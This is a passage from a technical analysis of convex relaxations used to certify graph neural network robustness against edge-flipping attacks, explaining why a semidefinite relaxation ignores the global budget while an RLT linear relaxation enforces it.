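A more general version of Bojchevski and Günnemann's argument had appeared a year before their paper, in work on pipelines. Kimizuka, Kim and Yamashita (2018), in *Solving Pooling Problems by LP and SOCP Relaxations and Rescheduling Methods*, studied the pooling problem, in which an operator sends material from several sources through blending tanks to plants at the lowest cost. Each tank holds a quantity p of some quality q. Mixing two batches gives p₃ = p₁ + p₂ and p₃q₃ = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. The problem has many products of two different variables, but no variable is squared.

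Their theorem covers any problem of the form

minimize wᵀQ₀w + q₀ᵀw + γ₀

subject to wᵀQₖw + qₖᵀw + γₖ ≤ 0 for k = 1, …, m.

The diagonal of each symmetric matrix Qₖ holds the coefficients of the squares, and the other entries hold half the coefficients of the products. A linear constraint has Qₖ = 0, and an equation can be written as two inequalities. The graph program fits this form once we reverse the sign of its objective.

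Let W be the lifted matrix for w, and let W̄ be the same matrix with an extra first row and column that contain 1 and the entries of w. The theorem compares three relaxations, which differ only in what they require of W̄:

- The semidefinite relaxation requires W̄ ⪰ 0.
- The second-order cone relaxation applies the 2×2 test to every pair of rows: W̄ᵢᵢ ≥ 0 and W̄ᵢⱼ² ≤ W̄ᵢᵢW̄ⱼⱼ. Problems of this kind are easier to solve than semidefinite programs and harder than linear ones.
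- The linear relaxation requires W̄ᵢᵢ ≥ 0 and 2|W̄ᵢⱼ| ≤ W̄ᵢᵢ + W̄ⱼⱼ.

Each requirement implies the next. A positive semidefinite matrix passes the 2×2 test for every pair of rows, and a matrix that passes it also meets the linear condition, because √(ab) is never more than (a + b)/2. Since this is a minimization, a larger set of permitted matrices can only lower the bound, so in general

linear bound ≤ second-order cone bound ≤ semidefinite bound ≤ true minimum.

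**Theorem (Kimizuka, Kim and Yamashita).** If Q₀, Q₁, …, Qₘ all have zero diagonals, the three relaxations have the same optimal value.

*Proof.* Take any solution (w, W) of the linear relaxation. Add a number a to every diagonal entry of W, where a is at least the largest eigenvalue of wwᵀ − W (the largest value of zᵀ(wwᵀ − W)z over vectors z of length 1). Then W + aI − wwᵀ is positive semidefinite, which is the same as saying that the new W̄ is. The change affects only the diagonal of W, and every Qₖ has zeros there, so the objective and all the constraints keep their values. The result is a solution of the semidefinite relaxation with the same objective value. The semidefinite bound is therefore no higher than the linear bound, and by the chain above it is no lower. The second-order cone bound lies between the two, so all three are equal. ∎

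Appendix 8.4 treats the case where the named products are all 0. If W is zero, the number a must be at least ‖w‖², the largest eigenvalue of wwᵀ, which is the same threshold as before. The theorem also covers products that appear in the objective or in longer equations, such as the blending rule.

The pair x = 0.3, β = 1 with a declared product of 0 shows how the relaxations can differ and still give the same bound. The linear relaxation allows 0 and 1 as the declared squares of x and β. The second-order cone relaxation requires at least 0.09 and 1. The semidefinite relaxation rules out both of these choices and requires larger values, such as 1.09 and 1.09. The adversary can satisfy this stricter constraint by raising the declared squares without penalty.

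A stronger result than the theorem also holds. When the diagonal entries are large enough, the linear relaxation allows any product to take any value. All three bounds therefore equal the bound from a plain linear program that treats each product as a variable independent of its factors.

The theorem helped Kimizuka and colleagues because it let them compute the semidefinite bound by solving only a linear program. But the relaxation fails to enforce a rule in their pipeline problem that at most one pipeline at a node may operate at a time. Earlier work had expressed this rule with a yes/no variable for each pipeline, then removed those variables by requiring that the products of the flows, over all pairs of pipelines at the node, add up to zero. Flows are never negative, so each product must be zero, which is a complementarity constraint like (4e). The same construction implies that the semidefinite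 relaxation lets every pipeline at a node run at once. The complete method makes up for this by solving a mixed-integer program after the relaxation, with the yes/no variables restored.

The theorem depends on which constraints the program includes. According to Anstreicher, the standard way to treat a linear equation in a semidefinite relaxation is to add its square as a constraint. A squared equation such as (β⁰ᵢⱼ + β¹ᵢⱼ)² = 1 contains squared variables, so adding it would violate the zero-diagonal condition. Bojchevski and Günnemann's relaxation has no such constraints.

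### A linear relaxation other than RLT

The linear relaxation in the theorem is unusually weak, so the theorem does not prove that semidefinite and linear relaxations are equally good for problems without squares.

The relaxation used by Kimizuka and colleagues comes from diagonally dominant matrices, in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) explains that all such matrices are positive semidefinite, by Gershgorin's circle theorem, and that a linear program can optimize over them. But some positive semidefinite matrices are not diagonally dominant, and a relaxation needs a set that contains them all. Kimizuka and colleagues therefore use the dual set, which consists of the matrices W̄ that satisfy zᵀW̄z ≥ 0 for every z with at most two nonzero entries, each 1 or −1. The semidefinite constraint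 requires this inequality for every vector z, while the relaxation requires it only for this short list. The test still compares products with squares, so it fails when the squares are unconstrained.

RLT, the reformulation-linearization technique, compares products with the limits on their factors. If x is at most 0.3 and β at most 1, then (0.3 − x)(1 − β) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

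product ≥ x + 0.3β − 0.3.

For x = 0.3 and β = 1, the right side is 0.3, so RLT rules out a declared product of 0. This inequality contains no square for the adversary to inflate. RLT does not belong in the chain of bounds above and can be stronger than the semidefinite relaxation.

### The same failure in the dual

Every relaxation of this type has a dual problem, which is to find the best proof of a bound. In this approach, called Lagrangian relaxation, we add the constraints to the objective with nonnegative weights η₁, …, ηₘ and find the largest number μ that the weighted sum never falls below. *A Semidefinite Programming Method for Integer Convex Quadratic Minimization* (2015) uses the same correspondence for another problem, where the Lagrangian and semidefinite relaxations are duals of each other and give the same bound.

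In the notation of the theorem, the proof is an identity that must hold for every w:

objective(w) + Σ ηₖ × constraintₖ(w) − μ = (1, w) S̄ (1, w)ᵀ, with S̄ ⪰ 0.

The expression on the right comes from the semidefinite condition. It is a sum of squares because S̄ is positive semidefinite, so it is never negative. At any permitted w, each constraintₖ(w) is at most 0, so the objective is at least μ.

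Now suppose every Qₖ has only zeros on its diagonal. The left side then contains no squared variables, so the corresponding diagonal entries of S̄ must be 0. By the 2×2 test, a positive semidefinite S̄ satisfies S̄ᵢᵢS̄ⱼⱼ ≥ S̄ᵢⱼ², so if S̄ᵢᵢ = 0, every other entry in row and column i is also 0. The entries for products of variables are therefore 0, and so is the first row apart from the constant in the top left corner. The semidefinite constraint then only requires that constant to be at least 0.

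The semidefinite condition has then contributed nothing, and the quadratic and linear terms on the left must cancel exactly:

Q₀ + Σ ηₖQₖ = 0 and q₀ + Σ ηₖqₖ = 0.

These are the conditions for an ordinary linear-programming proof that treats each product as an unrelated variable.

In the graph program, each named product occurs in exactly one condition of (4e) and nowhere in the objective, so no other term can cancel it. The weights on that condition must then cancel out, and the condition contributes nothing to the proof. The budget enters the program only through (4e), so no dual proof can use the budget.

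A semidefinite proof would normally handle a product xβ with an inequality such as (x + β)² ≥ 0, which expands to x² + 2xβ + β² ≥ 0. The proof then needs another constraint to eliminate x² and β², but the graph program has no such constraint.

The dual has no interior point. At such a point S̄ would be positive definite, meaning that zᵀS̄z > 0 for every nonzero z, and this would require a positive diagonal, which S̄ cannot have. Slater's condition, the usual guarantee that a semidefinite program and its dual have the same optimum, requires an interior point. Without that guarantee the two optima could differ, and the dual argument might then describe a weaker bound than the relaxation gives.

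Kimizuka and colleagues rule out a duality gap. The dual of their linear relaxation restricts S̄ to diagonally dominant matrices. When the diagonal is zero, this restriction reduces to the same cancellation conditions as in the semidefinite dual, so the two duals have equal values. By the theorem, the linear and semidefinite relaxations also have equal values. Linear programs have no duality gap even without an interior point, so all four values are equal. However, the paper warns that interior-point solvers frequently fail on problems without an interior point because of numerical instability.

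### Missing squares, not discreteness

Although edges are either present or absent, the quadratic program contains no discrete variables. Even its counters may take any value from 0 to 1, so an inability to handle discrete choices does not explain why the semidefinite relaxation fails.

If a quadratic function has no squared terms, a minimum over the box from 0 to 1 occurs at a corner, where every variable is 0 or 1. This is because the function is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so it reaches its minimum at an end of that variable's range. *Tight semidefinite programming relaxations for sparse box-constrained quadratic programs* (Khajavirad, 2026) treats a slightly wider class, in which no squared term has a positive coefficient. A minimum still occurs at a corner, and linear inequalities alone describe the smallest convex set that contains all the true combinations of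 variables and products.

Semidefinite relaxations can also work very well on discrete problems. The classic example is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each node is assigned 1 or −1, so every square is 1, and the relaxation includes the equations Xᵢᵢ = 1. In course notes on convex relaxation, Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) quote the well-known guarantee that the true maximum is at least 0.878 times the relaxed one. This guarantee depends on the fixed squares, which keep every product between −1 and 1. Without them, the relaxed maximum would be infinite for any graph with an edge.

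A closer comparison is the portfolio problem in *Tight SDP relaxations for cardinality-constrained problems* (Wiegele and Zhao, 2021), which is to find the least risky portfolio with a required return and at most 5, 10 or 20 stocks. Here xᵢ is the share of money in stock i, and yᵢ is a 0/1 variable that equals 1 if the portfolio leaves the stock out. The conditions xᵢyᵢ = 0 and a minimum on the sum of the yᵢ limit the number of stocks. This is almost the structure of the graph program, with a budget that acts through complementarity constraints.

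Here the semidefinite relaxation was nearly exact. Wiegele and Zhao tested it on markets of 200, 300 and 400 stocks, with 30 instances for each combination of market size and stock limit. The average gap to the best known portfolio was never more than 0.03%, and the largest gap was 0.48%. In 96% of cases the solution matrix had rank one, so every product was correct and the optimal portfolio could be read directly from it. The semidefinite programs took less than 40 seconds, whereas Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, typically still had a gap of 60 to 80% after 90 seconds on the original problem.

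Two features of the portfolio problem control the squares. A 0/1 variable satisfies yᵢ² = yᵢ, so the relaxation sets the diagonal entry for yᵢ equal to yᵢ. The objective is the portfolio's risk, a quadratic function that includes a positive multiple of each xᵢ², so inflating the square of xᵢ makes the portfolio look riskier. Putting both facts into Anstreicher's formula, with a declared product of 0, gives

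(entry for xᵢ²) ≥ xᵢ²/(1 − yᵢ) whenever yᵢ < 1.

The quantity 1 − yᵢ is the part of the stock limit that stock i uses. A holding of 0.3 that uses a full place has a square of 0.09. If it uses only half a place, the square must be at least 0.18, which doubles that stock's own contribution to the risk. For the same holding, this contribution grows without limit as 1 − yᵢ approaches zero. At yᵢ = 1, the excess in yᵢ's square is zero, so the product must be exact and the holding must be zero. The relaxation thus enforces the limit by increasing the risk when a holding uses less than a full place.

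The formula also shows that 0/1 variables would not be enough on their own. Suppose the switches in the five-edge example had to be binary, which the relaxation would encode by setting each switch's square equal to the switch. The entries for the squared damages would still be free, and the objective would not penalize large values. The adversary could set each complement 1 − βᵢ to 0.99, use 0.01 of the budget on each edge, and do the full damage of 0.3 through all five. By the formula, the entry for each xᵢ² then has to be at least 0.09/0.01 = 9. The relaxation allows this, even though xᵢ never exceeds 0.3 and its true square never exceeds 0.09. The total damage is again 1.5, and the adversary uses only 0.05 of its budget of 2.

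The "standard" semidefinite relaxation has this weakness in some versions but not others. Khajavirad's definition for variables between 0 and 1 includes the cap Yᵢᵢ ≤ yᵢ on every square, while the version that Bojchevski and Günnemann rejected has no caps.

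## What a certificate from a vacuous relaxation is worth

When the product conditions are vacuous, nothing connects the traffic in the graph program to the counters. Bojchevski and Günnemann did not report running the semidefinite relaxation, so the results below are derived from their equations rather than measured.

### The bound is the local-budget answer

Any traffic that satisfies the linear constraints (4b) to (4d) can be combined with counters that describe the clean graph, with β⁰ᵢⱼ = 0 and β¹ᵢⱼ = 1 for every fragile edge that exists, and the reverse for every fragile edge that does not. The left side of (4f) is then 0, which is within any budget B. The relaxed adversary can therefore reroute the walker in any way (4b) to (4d) allow without using any of the budget.

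The objective contains only traffic, so what remains is to maximize (4a) subject to (4b), (4c) and (4d). That is the linear program for local budgets, which has an exact solution. For every B ≥ 0,

semidefinite bound on the margin = exact worst-case margin under local budgets alone.

Policy iteration finds the same number with far less computation. With 1,000 fragile edges, the semidefinite program's list y has 4,000 entries and the matrix Y has 8,002,000 distinct entries, none of which affects the answer.

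How much this matters depends on how large the local budgets are. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann set bᵥ = max(dᵥ − 11 + s, 0), where dᵥ is the number of edges at node v in the clean graph and s is the attack strength. At s = 10, the adversary may change all but one of a node's edges. The citation graph Citeseer, as they processed it, has 2,110 nodes and 7,336 edges, so the local budgets add up to 7,336 − 2,110 = 5,226 changes. The fixed spanning tree rules out some of these, but an adversary meant to be limited to ten deletions could still make thousands. Without local budgets, the bound would cover every graph that the fragile edges can form.

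The bound is still exact when a worst attack under the local budgets changes no more than B edges, because the global budget allows that attack too. In all other cases the bound is too pessimistic. *On Tractable Convex Relaxations of Standard Quadratic Optimization Problems under Sparsity Constraints* (2023) contains a similar result for quadratic problems in which at most ρ variables may be nonzero. In one case, the semidefinite bound is tight only if the problem without this limit already has an optimal solution with at most ρ nonzero variables.

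### The five-edge example

In the five-edge example, the limits of 0.3 on each edge's damage play the part of the local budgets. The relaxed adversary again does 1.5 damage at no cost, so the bound on the margin is −0.5 for every budget:

| Budget | True worst-case margin | Semidefinite bound | Robust? | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | yes | no |
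| 2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | yes | no |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no | no |

The prediction is robust at the intended budget of two, but the verifier fails to certify it. The verifier also fails at a budget of zero, where the adversary can't change the input and the worst-case margin is the clean margin.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) defines the robustness radius of a prediction as the largest global budget it withstands. Here the radius is 3. A relaxation that ignores the budget cannot estimate a radius, because it certifies a prediction for all budgets or for none.

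The same paper describes a node with five incoming edges, all deletable, under a global budget of two. A simple lower bound on the sum of the neighbours' positive values allows all five edges to be deleted, so it is 0. But at least three edges must remain, so the sum of the three smallest values is a valid and tighter bound. Finding it only requires sorting the five values, whereas the semidefinite relaxation has no comparable step for tightening its bound.

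### What a positive bound proves

The relaxation is still sound, so a positive bound proves that the prediction is robust. If the clean margin in the example were 1.6 instead of 1.0, the bound would be 0.1, which would certify the prediction as robust.

It would also prove more than the user asked for, since the prediction would withstand all five flips, not just two. In the graph problem, a node certified at B = 10 is also certified at B = 1,000 if the local budgets stay the same. A verifier could fairly report such a node as robust under any global budget. Reporting it as "certified at B = 10" would be true but misleading, because a reader would assume that the limit of ten had helped to certify it.

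None of this justifies running the semidefinite program, because policy iteration certifies the same nodes. A plot of the number of certified nodes against B would be flat, at the number certified with local budgets alone.

### What a negative bound leaves open

For the threat model with a global budget, a negative bound does not show whether a prediction is robust. In the table, the bound is −0.5 both for a budget of three, where the prediction is robust, and for a budget of four, where it is not. A model with no nodes certified at B = 2 could therefore still be robust.

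The negative bound means that the prediction is not robust when only the local budgets apply. The local-budget program is exact, so some real graph within those budgets overturns the prediction, though it may need more than B changes. For their own relaxation, Bojchevski and Günnemann suggest building the graph that the relaxed solution describes and checking whether the prediction changes. With a vacuous budget, the verifier must also count the changed edges, because the attack is real only if there are at most B.

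The count has to come from the traffic, because the counters may describe the clean graph while the traffic runs through a heavily altered one. An analyst who relied on the counters could therefore find no attack. The traffic can also be ambiguous if two attacks are equally good, since a solver may return a mixture of them, with part of the traffic at an edge marked "on" and part marked "off".

One can still use an oversized attack by keeping B of its changes, undoing the rest, and testing the result. In the five-edge example with a budget of four, any four flips give a margin of −0.2, which proves that the prediction is not robust. With a budget of two, any two flips leave a margin of 0.4, which is the true worst case in this example because the damages are equal and add up. In a real graph the effects interact, so a failed attempt would not prove that the prediction is robust.

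### Using the bound inside a search

A bound that ignores the budget is more useful if the verifier tracks the budget separately, as the search algorithm of Lu and colleagues does. The algorithm first tries a fast test that can prove robustness, find an attack, or give no answer. If the test gives no answer, the algorithm picks an undecided edge and treats its two possible states as separate cases. Changing the edge uses one unit of budget, and once the budget runs out, all remaining edges keep their original state.

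Suppose the fast test for the five-edge example is the semidefinite bound, and the budget is two. The search decides one edge at a time whether to flip it. Once a branch has left two edges unflipped, at most three edges can be flipped in total, so the bound is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Once it has flipped two edges, the budget is used up and the margin is 0.4. Every branch reaches one of these points after two or three edges, which gives six final cases. All six have positive bounds, so together they certify the prediction, while checking every allowed combination would take sixteen cases.

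Lu and colleagues also measured how much a budget-aware bound helps such a search. With budgets of ten, adding the bound left the running time about the same or slightly longer and hardly changed the number of cases. They suggest that the tighter bounds helped little and took extra time to compute. However, their fast test takes much less computation than a semidefinite program, and the number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of fragile edges. A verifier that solves only one relaxation has no search to compensate for leaving out the budget.

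### Training on the bound

Certificates can also guide training. Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two losses designed to increase the worst-case margin. One puts the worst-case margins into the usual cross-entropy loss. The other adds a penalty of max(0, M − worst-case margin) for each rival class to the usual loss. This penalty is zero once the margin reaches a target M.

Training uses the gradient of the worst-case margin with respect to the scores. The margin at node t is a weighted sum of the scores, so by Danskin's theorem one can find the worst graph, hold it fixed, and differentiate. The gradient with respect to the predicted class's score at node i is the PageRank score of i in the worst graph, and the gradient with respect to the rival class's score at i is the negative of that number.

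With the semidefinite bound, this worst graph is chosen under the local budgets alone, so the gradients do not depend on B. In the three-node example with B = 0, the only permitted graph is the clean one, where the walker never visits s, so the correct gradient at s is 0. The relaxation uses the graph with the extra edge and gives a gradient of 1/6, so training would adjust the score at s to defend against an edge that the adversary is not allowed to add.

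The penalty would also stay active on predictions that are already safe. With a target of M = 0.3, the five-edge prediction should incur no penalty, because its true margin under a budget of two is 0.4. But its relaxed margin is −0.5, so it incurs a penalty of 0.8.

Such training need not be harmful. Bojchevski and Günnemann's training experiments used only local budgets, so they show roughly what training on the semidefinite bound would achieve. At the attack strength used in training, the share of certified nodes rose by about 13%. The F₁ score on Citeseer, a measure of accuracy on clean data, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 with one loss and 0.73 with the other. But nobody could tune this training to a chosen global budget.

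### When the bound is infinite

If the objective itself contains free products, the bound can be infinite, as in Anstreicher's example. The five-edge problem becomes such a case when we write it differently. Let aᵢ, between 0 and 1, record how hard the adversary attacks edge i, let βᵢ be the switch as before, and maximize

0.3 × (a₁β₁ + a₂β₂ + a₃β₃ + a₄β₄ + a₅β₅), with β₁ + … + β₅ ≤ 2.

The true maximum is still 0.6, since no aᵢ exceeds 1. But in the semidefinite relaxation, the entries for the products can grow without limit, so the bound on the damage is infinite. The bound on the margin can therefore be −0.5 or minus infinity, depending on how the analyst writes the same budget problem.

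### Tests for a vacuous budget

The simplest test is to change B and solve again. Zero is a good first budget because the right answer is the clean margin, which is easy to compute. But a relaxation can pass at zero and still fail at positive budgets. In the five-edge relaxation with binary switches, B = 0 forces every switch to 0, so the products become exact and the bound is correct. At B = 1, the relaxation again allows the full damage of 1.5. The test should therefore include several small positive budgets. Very large budgets are uninformative because even an exact method returns the same answer for every budget larger than the worst attack needs.

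Another test is to delete the semidefinite constraint and compare the bounds. Kimizuka and colleagues did nearly this by replacing it with weaker conditions in their pipeline problems. On the standard problem Foulds 3, the semidefinite, second-order cone and linear relaxations all gave −9.00, but took 318, 10 and 9 seconds respectively. The known optimum is −8, so a constraint can be vacuous even when the bound is fairly close to the optimum. A constraint may be irrelevant on one instance but not on others, so the comparison is worth repeating on several.

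Solvers usually return each constraint's weight in the dual, which Boyd and Vandenberghe call its multiplier in *Convex Optimization*. The multiplier of the budget constraint estimates how much the bound would change with one more unit of budget. In the five-edge example, each extra flip up to the fifth is worth 0.3, so the multiplier at B = 2 should be near 0.3, but the semidefinite relaxation gives 0. If the relaxation and its dual have the same optimum, a zero multiplier proves that deleting the constraint would not change the bound. This test needs a positive budget, because at B = 0 the limits βᵢ ≥ 0 can offset any weight on the budget constraint, and a solver may return a positive multiplier even if the constraint has no effect. The multiplier of the semidefinite constraint is a matrix, and in the graph program its entries for the products are all zero, as the dual argument showed.

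Another clue is that the diagonal entries of Y can become enormous, because the graph program does not penalize large values. *Projection, Degeneracy, and Singularity Degree for Spectrahedra* (2024) links unbounded solution sets of this kind to a dual without an interior point. In a small example from *Characterizing bad semidefinite programs* (2017), Y₁₁ is minimized subject to Y₁₂ = 1. The 2×2 test requires Y₁₁Y₂₂ ≥ 1, so Y₁₁ can approach its lower limit of 0 only if Y₂₂ grows without bound.

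Yet the budget can fail without large entries. In the five-edge example, the relaxation can reach the full damage of 1.5 with diagonal entries of only 0.39 for the damages and 1.3 for the complements of the switches. Neither number looks suspicious until it is compared with the largest value that the true square can take, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for a damage and 1 for a complement. An entry above that value shows that the relaxation has no effective limit on the square, but it does not show that the bound is looser as a result.

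Finally, one can compare the bound with exact answers on small cases. For the PageRank model, 15 fragile edges give 32,768 graphs, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. Sorting the graphs by their number of changes then gives the true worst-case margin for every budget. For ordinary message-passing networks, in which each layer combines the features of neighbouring nodes, exact verifiers can handle larger cases. Lu and colleagues tested their verifier, RobLight, on four-layer networks with deletion budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10. On the Cora citation graph with sum aggregation, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks in an average of 0.22 seconds, while GNNev, the verifier by Liu and colleagues, solved 8,122 within the limit of 300 seconds per task. Liu and colleagues caution that the computation their method needs grows quickly with the number of fragile edges, so such comparisons are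 practical only when that number is modest.

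## The linear relaxation that does enforce the budget

Bojchevski and Günnemann instead relaxed the product conditions (4e) with RLT. *Polyhedral Properties of RLT Relaxations of Nonconvex Quadratic Programs and Their Implications* (Qiu and Yıldırım, 2023) describes the technique's two stages. The reformulation stage multiplies pairs of linear constraints to produce quadratic constraints that every permitted point satisfies. The linearization stage then replaces each product of variables with a new variable, which leaves a linear program. The paper traces the name RLT to work on bilinear programs, which contain products of different variables but no squares. The plain semidefinite constraint is vacuous on this kind of problem.

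### Four inequalities for one product

Suppose y₁ lies between l₁ and u₁, and y₂ between l₂ and u₂. Then y₁ − l₁, u₁ − y₁, y₂ − l₂ and u₂ − y₂ are all at least 0. Multiplying a quantity for y₁ by one for y₂ gives another number that is at least 0. After we expand the brackets and write Y₁₂ for y₁y₂, the four possible pairings give the inequalities that Anstreicher lists:

- (y₁ − l₁)(y₂ − l₂) ≥ 0 gives Y₁₂ ≥ l₁y₂ + l₂y₁ − l₁l₂;
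- (u₁ − y₁)(u₂ − y₂) ≥ 0 gives Y₁₂ ≥ u₁y₂ + u₂y₁ − u₁u₂;
- (y₁ − l₁)(u₂ − y₂) ≥ 0 gives Y₁₂ ≤ l₁y₂ + u₂y₁ − l₁u₂;
- (u₁ − y₁)(y₂ − l₂) ≥ 0 gives Y₁₂ ≤ u₁y₂ + l₂y₁ − u₁l₂.

For a single product these are the McCormick inequalities. If x runs from 0 to an upper bound x̄, and β from 0 to 1, they reduce to

max(0, x + x̄β − x̄) ≤ product ≤ min(x, x̄β).

With x̄ = 0.3, the relaxation allows these values:

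| x | β | True product | Values allowed for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 only |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 only |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 to 0.15 |

The product is exact whenever either factor is at an end of its range, and the error can be largest in the middle. (Multiplying a variable's own limits together also caps its square, and such caps can repair the semidefinite relaxation.)

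Qiu and Yıldırım prove that if the original linear constraints describe a nonempty bounded region, the RLT region is bounded too, including in the product variables. The five-edge problem had an infinite semidefinite bound when its objective was 0.3 × (a₁β₁ + … + a₅β₅). Under RLT, each product is at most βᵢ because aᵢ is at most 1. The switches βᵢ add up to at most 2, so the bound on the damage is 0.6, which is exact.

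### When the product must be zero

A complementarity constraint sets the product to 0. Three of the four inequalities then become 0 ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 and x̄β ≥ 0, which hold anyway. The remaining one is

x + x̄β ≤ x̄.

The true condition xβ = 0 allows only points with x = 0 or β = 0, which form two sides of a rectangle. The inequality allows the triangle between those sides, which is the smallest convex set that contains them, so no convex relaxation of a single product condition can be tighter for the same x̄.

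In the five-edge example the condition is xᵢ(1 − βᵢ) = 0, so 1 − βᵢ takes the place of β and the inequality becomes xᵢ ≤ x̄βᵢ. Adding up the five edges gives

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ x̄(β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + β₄ + β₅) ≤ 2x̄.

With the correct upper bound, x̄ = 0.3, the total damage is at most 0.6 and the margin is at least 0.4, which is the exact answer. The relaxed adversary can now use half a unit of budget to do half the damage at an edge, but this doesn't help it, since four half flips do the same damage as two full ones.

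The answer depends on x̄. Suppose an analyst knows only that each damage is at most 0.6 and uses that number in the inequality, while the program still contains the limit xᵢ ≤ 0.3. The total damage can then reach 1.2. The bound on the margin drops to −0.2, and the certificate is lost. The same calculation for every budget gives:

| Budget | True worst-case margin | RLT bound, x̄ = 0.3 | RLT bound, x̄ = 0.6 | Semidefinite bound |
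|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With x̄ = 0.6, a full flip uses only half a unit of the budget. A budget of two allows four flips, and a budget of three allows all five, which makes the constraint vacuous.

The match at x̄ = 0.3 would still be exact if the five damages were unequal. As long as the damages are additive and each edge has its own correct upper bound, the relaxed adversary does best by using its budget on the most damaging edges, just as the real one does. In a graph the damages interact, so RLT is no longer exact.

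### The budget as a single constraint

In the graph program, let x̄ᵢ be an upper bound on the traffic xᵢ through node i. By (4c), no fragile edge from i can then receive more traffic than x̄ᵢ/dᵢ. Applying the inequality for a zero product to the two conditions in (4e), and using β¹ᵢⱼ = 1 − β⁰ᵢⱼ, gives

β⁰ᵢⱼ ≥ dᵢx⁰ᵢⱼ/x̄ᵢ and β¹ᵢⱼ ≥ dᵢx¹ᵢⱼ/x̄ᵢ.

The adversary wants the counters in the budget constraint (4f) to be as small as possible. For an edge that exists in the clean graph, the relevant counter is β⁰ᵢⱼ, so the adversary sets it to its lower limit. The other counter, β¹ᵢⱼ = 1 − β⁰ᵢⱼ, still meets its own limit, because the two lower limits add up to xᵢ/x̄ᵢ, which is at most 1. For an absent edge the same argument applies with the counters exchanged. Substituting the lower limits into (4f) removes every counter from the program and leaves the constraint in Bojchevski and Günnemann's Proposition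 3:

(5) (sum of dᵢx⁰ᵢⱼ/x̄ᵢ over fragile edges that exist in the clean graph) + (sum of dᵢx¹ᵢⱼ/x̄ᵢ over fragile edges that do not) ≤ B.

Their proof considers edges that are fully on or fully off. The derivation here also covers edges where the relaxed adversary splits the traffic.

Each term in (5) is the amount of budget used by changing one edge. It equals the traffic that the adversary diverts there divided by the most traffic that any fragile edge of that node could receive. A full flip at a node with the maximum traffic uses one unit of budget, and diverting half of that traffic uses half a unit. But a full flip uses less than one unit if the node's traffic is below its upper bound. At a node with a quarter of its maximum traffic, a flip uses 0.25 units, so one unit of budget allows four such flips.

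If B = 0, every term must be zero, so the adversary cannot divert any traffic and the bound is the clean margin for any finite x̄ᵢ. In the three-node example this gives the correct 0.7. For larger budgets, (5) is an extra constraint on the local-budget program, whose answer the vacuous semidefinite relaxation returns. With valid upper bounds, therefore,

semidefinite bound ≤ RLT bound ≤ true worst-case margin.

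The program made up of (4a) to (4d) and (5) is also small. Its only variables are xᵥ, x⁰ᵢⱼ and x¹ᵢⱼ, at most 16,782 in total for Citeseer. A full RLT relaxation is usually much larger, since Anstreicher counts n(n + 3)/2 variables for a problem with n original ones. The graph program needs inequalities only for the products that appear in it. A variable for any other product could be set to the actual product of its two factors, which always satisfies the four inequalities for that product, so adding them would not change the bound.

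According to Qiu and Yıldırım, solvers for nonconvex problems use RLT extensively even though tighter relaxations exist, because linear programming scales well to large problems and is generally much more numerically stable than semidefinite programming.

### Where the upper bounds come from

If the upper bound is too high, flips use too little of the budget and the certificate is weaker. A bound that is too low is worse, because the relaxation may exclude attacks that the real adversary can carry out.

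To find x̄ᵥ, Bojchevski and Günnemann give node v a reward of 1 and every other node a reward of 0. They run policy iteration with the same fragile edges and local budgets, which finds the graph where the walker visits v most often. The best graph does not depend on where the walk starts, so one run for each node v is enough for all target nodes.

This method needs a correction that the paper's description omits. Policy iteration maximizes the PageRank score πᵥ, but xᵥ equals πᵥ/(1 − kᵥ/dᵥ), where kᵥ is the number of "off" edges at v, so xᵥ can exceed the maximum possible score.

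A variant of the three-node graph shows why the choice of x̄ₜ matters. The clean graph now contains an edge from t to s that the adversary can delete, and the leads at t, p and s are 0.6, −1.5 and 0.9. The clean margin is 0.3, and deleting the edge lowers it to −0.1. The greatest PageRank score of t is 2/3. With x̄ₜ = 2/3, the deletion would use two units, exceeding a budget of one. The relaxed adversary could then divert only part of the traffic, and the resulting bound of 0.1 would be a false certificate. Dividing 2/3 by 1 − 1/2 gives the correct x̄ₜ = 4/3. The deletion then uses exactly one unit, and the bound is −0.1.

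A safe general rule is to divide the highest PageRank score of v by 1 − m/dᵥ, where m is the largest number of "off" edges that the local budget allows at v. Another option is to maximize xᵥ directly, subject to (4b), (4c) and (4d).

Even with the tightest valid upper bounds, some flips count as less than one flip against the budget. If aᵢ is the number of edges the walker can actually use at node i, the traffic on each of them is xᵢ/dᵢ = πᵢ/aᵢ. The amount a flip counts is therefore πᵢ/aᵢ divided by the largest value that πᵢ/aᵢ can take under the local budget.

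Suppose a node has ten edges and, for simplicity, that its PageRank score does not change. If the local budget allows nine deletions, the traffic per edge is greatest when only one edge is left. Deleting nine edges uses nine units of the global budget, as it should. Deleting just one leaves nine edges, each with a ninth of the maximum traffic, so that deletion uses only 1/9 of a unit. A global budget of ten would then allow one deletion at each of 90 such nodes. If the local budget allows only five deletions, a single deletion uses 5/9 of a unit, and the same global budget allows one at each of 18 nodes. A tighter local budget therefore also makes the relaxed global budget more accurate.

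Additions can also use too little of the budget. In the original three-node example, x̄ₜ is 4/3 because the walker returns to t when the edge is missing. Adding the edge lowers xₜ to 2/3, so the addition uses only half a unit of the budget.

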